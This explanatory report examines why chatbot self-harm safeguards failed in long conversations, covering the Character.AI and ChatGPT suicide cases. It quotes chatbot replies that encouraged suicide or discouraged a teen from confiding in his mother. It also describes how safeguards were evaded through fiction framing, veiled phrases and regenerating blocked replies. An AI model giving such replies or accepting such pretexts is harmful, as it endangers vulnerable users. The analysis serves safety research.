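# Why chatbot self-harm safeguards failed in long conversations before teenage suicides

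## How chatbots are kept from helping with self-harm, and what OpenAI admitted in 2025

A chatbot is a program that holds a written conversation with a person. The most widely used, ChatGPT, is made by the American company OpenAI and runs on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. People use chatbots for homework and coding, and many also talk to them about personal problems. Up to one in eight adolescents in the United States have turned to a chatbot for mental health support, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026).

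Developers use safeguards to stop chatbots from giving harmful replies, such as encouraging suicide or helping someone carry it out. Some safeguards are part of the model, and others work from outside it. Several families say these safeguards failed their children, who died by suicide after talking for weeks or months with ChatGPT or with invented characters on an app called Character.AI. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. On the same day, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

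### What the model reads before it replies

A language model keeps no record of a conversation. Each request to it is "independent and stateless", according to OpenAI's developer documentation, so the software around the model has to resend the earlier messages and replies each time the user writes. The model reads all of this text, which engineers call the context, and produces one reply. A user's message and the chatbot's reply together are called a turn.

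When a conversation starts, the context holds some standing instructions from the company and the user's first message. By the user's 300th message, if everything still fits, it holds the same instructions and 599 messages, 299 of them written by the chatbot. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, compares the context to working memory in its documentation page *Context windows* and warns that more of it "isn't automatically better" because accuracy and recall fall as the text grows.

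The context also has a maximum size, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A 2024 version of GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raine suit, could take 128,000 tokens, and Anthropic's current models take up to a million. When a conversation exceeds the limit, a chat app may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, so the model may no longer receive a user's first mention of suicide. Memory, a feature that carries information from earlier conversations into later ones, can add old material back to the context.

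The numbers set inside a model during training are the same at turn 300 of a conversation as at turn 1. If its safety training seems to wear off, the input text has changed, which changes how likely each possible response is.

### The layers of safeguard

Saltz and Leibowicz sort safeguards by whether they belong to the model, the product around it or the company's policies. The distinction matters because a weakness in the model doesn't necessarily affect a separate program or a person working alongside it.

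The innermost layer is safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to point people in crisis to help. Anthropic said in December 2025 that it trains Claude to do this partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers. The company decides what counts as appropriate from people's recorded preferences and its own view of how Claude should behave. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive language. Such training gives a model a strong tendency to respond safely, but this is weaker than a rule that software enforces. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on single messages that showed clear risk, the model responded appropriately 98.6% of the time.

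The next safeguard is the developer's standing instructions, often called the system prompt, which the model reads before the user's first message. Claude's system prompt includes guidance on sensitive conversations. According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Create a conversation*, such instructions take precedence over the user's. The developer can change them without retraining the model, but they work only because training taught the model to follow them. They also make up a smaller share of the context as a conversation grows.

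A moderation classifier is a program, separate from the model, that scores messages or images for risks such as self-harm. A developer can request scores along with a reply, but OpenAI notes in its guide that the model "still generates normally", and the developer has to decide what to do with the result. OpenAI suggests filtering the content, sending it for review or taking action on the account. The company said in August 2025 that in ChatGPT itself, classifiers automatically block replies that go against the safety training, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. A user cannot wear a classifier down by arguing with it, since it takes no part in the conversation. It can still miss things, depending largely on the score at which it acts and how much of the conversation it receives. A program that scores one message at a time cannot connect an odd question with something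 the user wrote an hour earlier.

Crisis referrals, which direct the user to a hotline or other human help, can come from inside the model or from outside it. In August 2025 ChatGPT's came from the model itself, which OpenAI had trained to name the 988 hotline in the United States and Samaritans in Britain. OpenAI described this logic as "built into model behavior". On Claude's website a classifier scans the conversation and triggers a banner listing helplines. Anthropic's written protocol extends the banner to fiction that centers on suicide. The difference matters because a referral that depends on safety training can weaken if that training does, while a banner fails only when the classifier does. When the filters on Google's Gemini rate a prompt as high risk, it responds with crisis resources and does not continue the conversation, according to Saltz and Leibowicz. They doubt that this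 is good care, because a phone number is not a safety plan and clinicians get better results when they hand a patient over to the next helper directly.

OpenAI's August 2025 post describes human reviewers for conversations in which users plan to harm others, but no equivalent for self-harm. The company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. Early that year, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a republished New York Times report. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced an option for adults to name someone whom the company may alert about possible self-harm after a reviewer has looked at the conversation. The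 company tries to complete that review within an hour, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up.

The outermost layer controls who may use the chatbot and which version they get. Anthropic requires users of Claude's website to be at least 18 and asks them to confirm it. OpenAI accepts teenagers. In *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), OpenAI described parental controls with quiet hours and self-harm alerts. It also described a system it was still building to estimate a user's age, which would default to the under-18 version when in doubt. Teenagers can lie about their age, and alerts can fail to arrive, as Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

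### What OpenAI said on August 26, 2025

OpenAI's post has the same date as the court's stamp on the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), but it does not mention the suit. It refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, and says that the company had planned to publish more after its next major update but felt it was important to do so now. Godoy, in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide*, reported that a spokesperson gave Reuters almost the same account of long conversations as the post, without specifically addressing the family's allegations. OpenAI therefore admitted a general weakness in its product without conceding that this weakness explained what ChatGPT wrote to Adam Raine.

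OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and can sometimes be less reliable in long ones: "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade." It gave the example that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period may eventually give an answer that goes against the safeguards. The company said it was strengthening its protections in long conversations and researching how to make ChatGPT still respond appropriately when a user expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another.

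OpenAI also listed a separate shortcoming: its systems had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe it was. The company was adjusting the thresholds. It did not connect this problem with conversation length, but the two are related because a harmful reply reaches the user only if the model produces it and the classifier fails to block it. Degraded safety training explains why the model produces such a reply, but not why the classifier lets it through.

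The promises went well beyond these two repairs. OpenAI planned to

- respond to other kinds of distress, such as that of a user who has not slept for two nights and feels invincible;
- make emergency services reachable in one click, and perhaps build a network of licensed therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT;
- make it easier to contact friends or relatives, possibly with an option for ChatGPT to alert a chosen person in severe cases;
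- strengthen protections for teenagers and introduce parental controls.

About a week later, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that within a month it would roll out the parental controls and start sending sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

In the post, OpenAI did not say how many messages it takes for reliability to fall, how far it falls, which models are affected, which "parts" of the training degrade, or why safety training might weaken with length. The only performance figure compared two models' responses in mental health emergencies: GPT-5, which had become ChatGPT's default model that month, gave at least 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses than GPT-4o. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its updated model was over 95% reliable in longer conversations, The Decoder reported.

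### Three things that failure in a long conversation can mean

A chatbot has some chance, *p*, of replying unsafely to a given kind of message, such as a plea for encouragement from someone who has said they want to die. Erosion is a rise in *p* for the same message as the conversation gets longer. A tester could look for erosion by sending the same message at turn 1 and at turn 200 of many conversations and comparing how often the reply is unsafe.

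Accumulated exposure needs no change in *p* at all. It is the greater chance of at least one unsafe reply that comes simply from having more turns. If failures are independent of one another, the chance of at least one in *n* such messages is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Anthropic's 98.6% figure leaves a 1.4% chance that the reply to a single high-risk message falls short. If each reply is independent, the chance of at least one poor reply is about 13% over 10 such messages, 51% over 50, and 76% over 100. These figures are illustrative and don't estimate the risk of any real product, because a reply can miss Anthropic's standard without being dangerous, and few people send a hundred messages of that severity. But they show how a safeguard that never weakens can still be likely to fail at least once over months of conversation. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because every reply becomes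 part of the context, so one bad answer may make the next more likely. In that case, the safeguard itself would weaken as the conversation continued.

The user may also change. Their messages may grow more dangerous, or they may learn to disguise them as fiction or research. Saltz and Leibowicz explain "multi-turn safety degradation" with the case of a user who slowly persuades the model to bypass its rules. The change can also be less deliberate, with no attempt at disguise. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI described requests that look ordinary on their own but carry a different meaning beside earlier signs of distress. It called recognizing such risk "a difficult, long-term challenge".

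A chatbot's answers may get worse over a long conversation because its safeguards weaken or because the user gets better at evading them, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had one copy of a model play a persistent user with a harmful aim while another copy answered, for up to 51 replies, and used a classifier to rate the safety of both sides' messages. In parts of the conversations, the simulated user's messages became safer by the classifier's standard while the answers kept getting worse. This suggests that the safeguards weakened, but it is not conclusive. Salmani and Lewis warn that a message the classifier rates as safe may still pursue the harmful aim through hints, and their test requests concerned medical advice and weapons, not suicide.

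Published scores often blur these distinctions. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of Anthropic's multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm, compared with 98.6% of single high-risk messages. The gap may not reflect erosion, because the longer tests use different scenarios and also grade such things as whether Claude asks clarifying questions. OpenAI's hotline example is also ambiguous. Erosion would produce a good answer early and a bad one "eventually", but so would a small, constant risk of failure over enough messages. The company did not say whether the later message in its example resembled the first.

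### The question in dispute

The families, the companies and outside researchers disagree about why the safeguards failed in the conversations that preceded these deaths. One explanation is that nobody yet knows how to make safety training hold reliably through a very long conversation. Another is that the companies designed their products badly, favoring features that kept young people talking over protections they could already have added. The Raines, for instance, allege that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations or flagged them for human review, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The third is that the users misused the chatbots, and that the chatbots did not cause the deaths.

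## The Character.AI cases

Character.AI is a companion chatbot app, on which people talk to chatbots designed to act as a friend, partner or fictional character. The characters include teachers, therapists and figures from video games, and users create most of them. The creator supplies a name, a description, an opening line and perhaps some sample dialogue, and the company's language model writes everything the character says after that.

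Juliana Peralta, 13, of Thornton, Colorado, and Sewell Setzer III, 14, of Orlando, Florida, were both Character.AI users. Peralta died by suicide in November 2023 and Setzer in February 2024. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. Her case was the first in a US federal court to accuse an AI company of causing a user's death, according to *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025), a New York Times Magazine report that draws on chats Garcia recovered from her son's account. Peralta's parents sued in September 2025.

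### Safeguards on the app in 2023 and early 2024

While the two children were using Character.AI, the site displayed a line in small type saying that everything the characters said was made up. Its terms of service had banned the promotion of self-harm since at least October 2023, according to Harrison Dupré's *After Teen’s Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*.

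The company also had a filter that withheld replies that broke its guidelines. Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) gives the best description of it. In August 2024, a tester working for her side posed as a 13-year-old, and the filter interrupted a character's sexual messages eight times without ending the conversation. Garcia alleges that the company had changed the filter's settings about a month earlier, which implies that there was an older version. How the filter handled talk of suicide in 2023 is not public.

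The app had no crisis banner until around October 2024, roughly two years after launch, a company spokesperson confirmed to The Washington Post (*A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot*, 2025). The company added a separate model for teenagers that December, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). Apple's App Store listed the app as suitable for ages 12 and up until about July 2024, and Garcia alleges that nothing prevented minors from using it.

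In 2023, then, a child who wrote about suicide on Character.AI would see a hotline only if the character itself happened to mention one.

### Sewell Setzer III

Garcia believes that her son started using the app on April 14, 2023, two weeks after his 14th birthday, which means he used it for about ten and a half months. He tried various characters at first, but by the summer he was mostly writing to one based on Daenerys Targaryen, a princess in the television series *Game of Thrones*, and soon he was doing so almost every day. The character played his lover, and many of the chats were sexual, although according to Garcia's complaint he had mentioned his age on the app. When he wrote that he was falling in love, it responded in kind. It later told him not to entertain the romantic interest of other women.

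Over the same months he quit basketball, withdrew from his family and fell asleep in class after a long session on the app. His parents sent him to a therapist, who saw him five times in late 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and advised him to spend less time on social media.

The earliest mention of suicide that Barron dates is from September 2023, when Setzer opened a new chat with a therapist character called "Are-you-feeling-okay" and wrote that he might kill himself. The character pleaded with him not to and suggested talking to family or friends or contacting a suicide hotline. He answered that it didn't understand. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbot never urged her son to talk to a human who could help. Her account fits the published Daenerys chats but not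 this conversation with the therapist character.

The Daenerys chatbot responded differently depending on his wording. That winter he told it that he wanted to kill himself. When he used words such as "suicide", according to Barron, the chatbot argued against suicide, writing in one reply that it could never forgive itself if he died. When he wrote that he was trying to reach it and would see it soon, it encouraged him. In one conversation it asked whether he had a plan. His answer fit the story's medieval setting more than his life in suburban Florida, and a few minutes later the chat had returned to sexual role-play.

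Garcia's complaint contains a worse reply. She alleges that Daenerys kept bringing up suicide after her son first mentioned it. She also alleges that when he said he was considering something but did not know if it would work, the chatbot replied, "That's not a reason not to go through with it." The complaint's narrative quotes only this sentence, and its meaning depends on the rest of the reply. If the chatbot was encouraging him, then even plain language from a user about suicide did not reliably produce a safe answer.

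On February 23, 2024, his parents took his phone away after trouble at school. He wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about "Dany", the Daenerys chatbot. Five days later he found the phone and opened the app. He promised the chatbot that he would come home, and it asked him to come as soon as possible. He wrote, "What if I told you I could come home right now?" The chatbot replied, "Please do, my sweet king," and he died moments later.

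Setzer's case may not fit the pattern OpenAI described, in which a chatbot responds well at first and badly after many messages. Although he received a hotline referral in September and the reply "please do" in February, the referral came from a different character in a newly opened chat. Neither Barron nor Garcia reports that Daenerys ever mentioned a hotline. The worse reply also need not mean that safeguards had weakened, because the messages were different. During the same winter, Daenerys opposed Setzer's plain statements and encouraged his veiled ones, and his last messages were veiled. In the first exchange about "coming home" that Barron reports, from late 2023, the character already answered "Just … come home," so protection against that phrase seems to have been missing from the start.

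Tests by Garcia's side, which took about two hours in all, also suggest that the safeguards could fail without months of conversation. In June 2024 a tester posing as a 13-year-old told a character "I don't want to be here anymore". The character first expressed worry that it was too dangerous, then invited the tester to "come to my reality". Garcia's lawyers chose which results to publish, so the tests show that characters could give such replies quickly, but not how often they did.

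Former Google employees told Barron that they had seen the same weakness in Meena, a chatbot that Character.AI's founders had built at Google. Making Meena respond correctly was easy when someone spoke openly of suicide, but much harder when the person hinted at it.

The safeguards may still have weakened somewhat during the conversation. "Coming home" acquired its meaning over months, and a long romantic exchange may have made the model more likely to continue the role-play. Testing that would require Daenerys's replies to the same phrase at many points in the conversation, and only a few have been published.

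### Juliana Peralta

Peralta downloaded Character.AI in August 2023 and died less than three months after she began talking to Hero, a chatbot based on a character in the video game *Omori*. Journalists at the Post and the CBS program *60 Minutes* each read about 300 pages of these chats. At first, the chats were about friends and difficult classes. Later, she told Hero 55 times that she was feeling suicidal, according to CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025).

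Hero's published replies are affectionate and oppose suicide. When she wrote that she was going to write a suicide letter, it told her to stop and added, "We have to work through this together, you and I." It also suggested she tell people in her life how she felt, and advised her to go to a therapy appointment her mother had made, but she died about a week before the appointment. Her parents allege that Hero repeatedly encouraged her to return to the app, gave her no crisis resources, alerted nobody and never stopped chatting. In CBS News' *Colorado family sues AI chatbot company after daughter's suicide*, her mother, Cynthia Montoya, described the usual response as a "pep talk" and compared it to telling a wall.

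The idea that safeguards eroded over time fits this case even less well than Setzer's. The Washington Post found that Hero's tone stayed optimistic as the girl's messages grew darker. If each of the 55 messages had an independent 10% chance of prompting Hero to mention a hotline, the chance of it never mentioning one would have been 0.9⁵⁵, or about 0.3%. The messages were not independent, but if her parents are right that no crisis resource ever appeared, the most likely reason is that Hero hardly ever offered one at any stage.

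Hero repeatedly gave much the same inadequate answer, so accumulated exposure does not describe her case well either. Unlike in Setzer's case, the press accounts quote no reply in which the chatbot encouraged her to die.

Both children repeatedly wrote "I will shift" in their journals, apparently referring to an idea from online forums that people can move their consciousness into another reality. According to her parents' complaint, Peralta discussed this idea with Hero. Like "coming home", the phrase let the children write about leaving their lives in words that a filter looking for "suicide" would miss.

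### How role-play affects a crisis response

A bank's chatbot is built to complete a task, whereas a companion is "designed to try to form a relationship, or to simulate a relationship", as Robbie Torney of the nonprofit Common Sense Media told Fortune. Users come partly for a character that stays in role, and a crisis referral may require the model to break character. Unlike a princess in a medieval fantasy, a therapist character can suggest a hotline without leaving its role, which may be why the only referral reported in Setzer's chats came from one of these characters.

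Characters advertised as support for people in distress did not always respond helpfully, though. Soon after the company added its crisis banner in October 2024, Harrison Dupré held 16 conversations with such characters, and the banner appeared in three. When asked for a hotline, one character replied, "You have me, why do you need other humans".

Romance makes the conflict sharper. "Please come home" is what a separated lover in a story would write, so a reply can be both good role-play and a dangerous answer to a suicidal child. Daenerys's attempts to dissuade Setzer are ambiguous for the same reason, since a devoted lover would also say that she could never forgive herself. The model may have written those lines because its safety training worked, or only because they suited the part. In the second case, the lines did not come from a safeguard that could have weakened.

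Garcia and the company disagree about how far the product was meant for romance. Garcia alleges that the company designed its characters to engage users sexually. The company's spokesperson said that users create almost all of the characters. In one of the plaintiff's tests, the tester created a character with the instruction that she would never kiss anyone or fall in love, but she kissed the tester after a few exchanges. In that instance, at least, the romance came from the company's model and not from the character's creator.

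Two ordinary features gave users further influence over what they read:

- **Editing.** Users could rewrite a character's reply. The altered text then stayed in the conversation, so the model could go on from words it had never produced.
- **Regenerating.** Users could swipe for a different reply. When the content filter blocked a message, the warning itself offered this option. Harrison Dupré, posing as a 15-year-old, had a reply about dying together blocked, tapped the button and received one that went along with the idea.

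Repeatedly regenerating a reply raises the chance of seeing an unsafe one without making the conversation longer. If each attempt has a 10% chance of getting an unsafe reply past the filter, ten attempts have about a 65% chance of producing at least one. Nothing published shows that either child used the regenerate button this way.

### What the public record lacks

Some of the replies in Setzer's chats are labeled "edited." Garcia acknowledges in her complaint that she cannot tell whether the original versions were more or less harmful. She believes the screenshots in the complaint are unaltered unless they carry that label.

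The record of the last exchange is also incomplete. Garcia testified that her son made other statements in the minutes before his death. She said her lawyers had read them but she had not been allowed to, because the company claimed them as trade secrets. Some of the earlier conversations have no exact date. The complaint dates one only to "sometime in 2023". In that conversation, a character allegedly ignored his repeated wish to die and turned the chat sexual. Without dates and the number of turns, an outsider cannot check whether the replies changed as the conversation got longer.

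Journalists have read Peralta's chats with Hero. Montoya says her daughter also had sexual conversations with 10 to 20 other characters, but much less is known about those. For both children, the record does not show how the company trained its model to respond to mentions of suicide, how much of a long conversation the model could process, or whether anyone at the company saw the messages.

The chats also cannot show what caused the deaths. Setzer had a recent diagnosis, and his mother attributes his decline to the app. Peralta's parents said she had mild anxiety but had been doing well. Character.AI expressed sympathy to the families and said it had always prioritized safety.

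The judge let much of Garcia's case proceed and scheduled a trial for November 2026, which might have revealed the full transcripts and the company's own records. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle her suit and four others in Colorado, New York and Texas (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The filings contained no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*), and no court tested either family's account.

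## The ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine used ChatGPT for about seven months before he died on April 11, 2025, at age 16. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death, and their lawyers have quoted many of them, often with dates. The fullest account is the *First Amended Complaint*, a revised version of the suit by the family's law firm, Edelson PC. The lawyers chose which passages to quote, and the Raines' inferences from them are allegations.

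Adam paid for ChatGPT Plus and used the GPT-4o model, according to the complaint and *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents the family.

### September to December 2024: homework and first confidences

In September and October 2024, Adam asked ChatGPT questions that didn't call for a safeguard. In September he asked about geometry, chemistry, the Hundred Years' War and Spanish verbs. In October he went over California's driving rules and asked which universities were hard to get into and whether a biochemistry degree could lead to medicine.

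Late that fall he asked why he felt lonely, anxious and bored but not sad. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. He wrote that his dog and grandmother had recently died and that he felt nothing. ChatGPT replied that numbness can be the brain's way of protecting itself. When he called life meaningless, it linked his outlook to absurdism and nihilism and asked what still mattered to him. He answered that he lived for his family.

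The Raines object that ChatGPT did not suggest seeing a mental health professional. It could have, but the messages they quote from these weeks do not mention suicide, so a safeguard that detects suicidal language would not have flagged them.

In December, Adam wrote that it calmed him to know suicide was an option if something went terribly wrong. ChatGPT replied that he was not alone and had nothing to be ashamed of, and that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". The quoted reply does not mention a hotline or suggest that he talk to anyone. OpenAI's example of a weakening safeguard begins with a correct referral, but the published record of Adam's conversations does not. However, Adam's message fell short of suicidal intent, and the lawyers may have left out part of the reply.

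### January to mid-March 2025: referrals alongside dangerous answers

The Raines allege that by January, ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with their son, Adam. They say that for months he would ask about a method and ChatGPT would give detailed information, sometimes with crisis resources. When he asked for more, it would continue. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) similarly summarizes the original suit as alleging that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

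The complaint does not give a date for the first crisis referral. According to the family, Adam could receive both a referral and the information it should have replaced.

The Raines say his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, according to *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025).

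Some of ChatGPT's March replies were much better than the December one. On March 10 Adam asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal, and it said that what he described was suicidal ideation. He then told it he had prepared an attempt many times without going through with it. ChatGPT called this active suicidal ideation and told him the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to".

His messages became more explicit after that. He wrote that he would kill himself that night, that he was going to write his letter, and, a few hours later, that he still wanted to do it. The Raines acknowledge that ChatGPT answered each message with a gentle suggestion to reach out for help, but they complain that it then kept chatting. Nobody at OpenAI intervened either. The company was not yet looking for such conversations, so the product offered a user in immediate danger little more than the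 model's suggestion to get help.

### March 21: a request presented as fiction

On March 21 Adam asked a general question about the methods people most often use. ChatGPT answered at length and added that it could help him make the details accurate if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle", and that it was also there for him if he had personal reasons.

He then asked a more practical question. This time ChatGPT gave him crisis resources instead of an answer. He wrote, "No, I'm building a character right now." ChatGPT thanked him for clarifying and answered the question, then gave detailed instructions.

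The safeguard worked for only one message. The Raines argue that ChatGPT taught their son how to get around it, since it brought up fiction before he did. ChatGPT did offer that excuse first, and Adam used it shortly afterward, which complicates any claim that he outwitted the system.

It is less clear whether the length of the conversation mattered. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had the full history of his suicidal thoughts when it accepted his excuse that the request was for fiction, which should have made the excuse hard to believe. But a chatbot might accept the same excuse from a stranger in the second turn of a new chat. If so, the reply can be explained without assuming that the safeguards weakened as the conversation went on.

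At 4:17 the next morning, Adam returned and described a suicide attempt. His family says he had followed the instructions. ChatGPT told him he was not an idiot and what he had done was not weakness, then explained more about the method. The complaint quotes no referral from this exchange, though the main quotation ends with an ellipsis.

### March 22 to 27: replies that discouraged him from telling his family

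Adam told ChatGPT that it was the only one who knew about his attempts. It thanked him for trusting it.

On March 24 Adam reported another attempt, sent a photograph of a visible injury and asked whether anyone would notice. ChatGPT said people might, and suggested clothing that would cover it. Adam later wrote that he had tried to let his mother see the injury and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT answered that this must feel like confirmation of his worst fears, and added, "You're not invisible to me." When he said he would do it one of these days, it replied that it would not try to talk him out of his feelings.

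Three days later he told ChatGPT that he had tried to harm himself again and felt no effect. It warned him that he was in serious danger and that symptoms could appear later. It also told him that he should get medical attention, as the Raines concede.

Within hours, after Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT told him it was "okay—and honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain for now. A few minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and proposed making their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you". It also offered to help him think about whom he might talk to in real life, or to keep the matter between the two of them.

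Adam was proposing a way to be rescued, and ChatGPT argued against it. Refusing to give instructions would not have helped because he had not asked for any. A classifier that detects instructions or encouragement to self-harm might also miss a reply that sounds caring and contains neither.

ChatGPT gave the medical warning and the advice about his mother on the same day, so Adam had been using it for about the same length of time in both cases. If long use simply weakened the safety training, it should have weakened the medical warning too. The model seems to have handled a physical emergency better than a question about whom to trust. That difference could have existed from the start, or long use could have damaged one kind of response more than the other.

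### April 4 to 11: the last exchanges

On April 4 Adam sent ChatGPT photographs of fresh injuries, and it gave first-aid advice. He made light of the injuries, and it moved on to his depression. When he asked whether he should have them checked, it suggested medical attention and told him, "I'm here with you."

Two days later, the Raines allege, ChatGPT discussed with him how his death would look and praised his plan as if it were a piece of writing. The next day he said he wanted to go to the first day of school, see if anything had changed, and then kill himself, and ChatGPT replied that this made "complete sense".

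Early on April 10, Adam wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong, and that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. ChatGPT said that his parents would carry the weight for the rest of their lives, but that he did not owe them survival. It offered to help him write them a letter. The complaint gives two dates for this exchange, five days before his death in its introduction and one day before in its detailed narrative.

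Later that night ChatGPT helped him take alcohol from his parents' cabinet without waking them, and treated it as a game. Its memory had recorded that he was 16, according to the complaint. Any rule about minors should have blocked this request, whether or not the model recognized that he was suicidal.

At 4:33 a.m. on April 11, he sent a photograph of what he had prepared and asked whether it would work. ChatGPT gave a technical assessment and offered to improve the setup. It added that if he had another reason for asking, they could talk about it. When he told it plainly what the setup was for, ChatGPT answered, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it," and confirmed its assessment. His mother found his body a few hours later. The classifier had scored the last photograph at zero for self-harm risk, according to Hendrix's summary of the original suit.

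On March 21, ChatGPT first responded to a practical question about a method with crisis resources, and answered only after Adam used the story about a character. On April 11 he gave no such story and even removed the ambiguity himself, and ChatGPT still answered. This is the best sign in the published chats that the safeguards had weakened, but it is not proof. The two requests differed in wording, only one included a photograph, and ChatGPT had answered a general question about methods on March 21 before Adam offered any excuse.

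The final exchange makes it unlikely that the early warnings had dropped out of the context. ChatGPT's last quoted reply mentioned the date in August that Adam had set for his death, so the context still contained enough of the history to show that he was planning to die.

The greater chance of a rare failure over months of use does not explain much by itself either. ChatGPT gave the harmful replies to some of his gravest messages, on several days close together, so they do not look like rare accidents scattered through harmless conversation.

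### OpenAI's account of the same chats

OpenAI first responded to Arshad by expressing sympathy and saying it was reviewing the filing. In its answer to the suit in November 2025, the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had not caused his death. It also argued that he had misused ChatGPT by getting around its safeguards.

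Much of this fits the family's version. The Raines acknowledge repeated referrals, which they call "perfunctory", and they quote Adam's statement that he had been suicidal since about the age of 11. The two sides disagree about how much a referral matters when the same chatbot also supplies instructions or advises a boy not to confide in his mother. A hundred referrals do not make up for those replies, but they do show that the safety training was still having some effect.

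The total also means little without dates, which OpenAI's public account doesn't include. By the family's count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, so 100 referrals would be roughly one for every two mentions. If most of the referrals came in the winter and few in April, that would be strong evidence that the safeguard weakened over time. If they continued at the same rate to the end, the better explanation would be that the safeguard never did much more than recommend help.

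### Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh, Lebanon, died by suicide on April 22, 2026, about a year after Adam Raine. His family sued OpenAI in San Francisco that October. OpenAI had announced its first round of fixes between the two deaths.

Mathias liked photography, painting and hiking, and his father, Charbel, remembers him as religious and bright. He began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, editing photo captions and questions about faith, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). His family did not worry about his use of it. His lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

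In January 2026, the conversations turned to nihilism, the meaning of life, and the philosophers Nietzsche, Camus, Epicurus and Schopenhauer, according to *تفاصيل دعوى ضد OpenAI.. فى لبنان بعد أن تسبب ChatGPT في وفاة* (2026), a report on the complaint in the Egyptian newspaper Youm7. The family alleges that ChatGPT called suicide a "quiet and dignified" act (translated from the newspaper's Arabic) and romanticized the deaths of ancient figures such as the Roman philosopher Seneca, who it said died in "classic Stoic fashion".

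It matters whether Mathias or ChatGPT brought up these themes. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, stated that ChatGPT led Mathias into these conversations "unprompted". According to The Focal's account of the complaint, the change came after he mentioned reading a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, and ChatGPT then took on the role of a philosophical mentor. If so, Mathias raised an ordinary subject for a curious teenager, and ChatGPT took it in a dark direction. But Stoic writers discussed suicide, and a student might well ask about that. Only the messages between the mention of the book and the first talk of death would show who brought it up.

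If the allegation is right, his case doesn't fit well with the idea that a determined user wears down a chatbot's resistance. It would also expose a gap in safeguards that are triggered only when the user says something alarming. One line the family objects to is "the unexamined life is not worth living", which Plato attributes to Socrates and philosophy students read in their first weeks. A classifier that blocked it would also block a lot of harmless homework help. The danger would come from the buildup of such lines in one particular 15-year-old's conversations.

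Youm7 reports that at about 2:10 a.m. on March 30, Mathias asked ChatGPT directly whether he should end his life. About six minutes later, ChatGPT sent a reply that the newspaper renders as "this is true freedom". Chatbots usually answer within seconds, so other messages may have passed in between. If so, ChatGPT's first response could have been better or worse than the one the family quotes.

The family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, although the platform had his age. These allegations don't establish whether it offered him a hotline, or whether he could have used that hotline in Lebanon. According to the suit, 23 days later, on the day he died, he told ChatGPT that he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and it helped him. If he put it that plainly, the failure was not due to veiled wording like Sewell Setzer's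 "coming home".

The record is thinnest on the points that would show whether length mattered:

- **Model.** The lawyers' statement and the press reports do not name it. Tech Justice Law says that the group of lawsuits the case should join concerns GPT-4o, but GPT-5 had been ChatGPT's default since August 2025. Mathias probably used a newer model than Adam Raine did.
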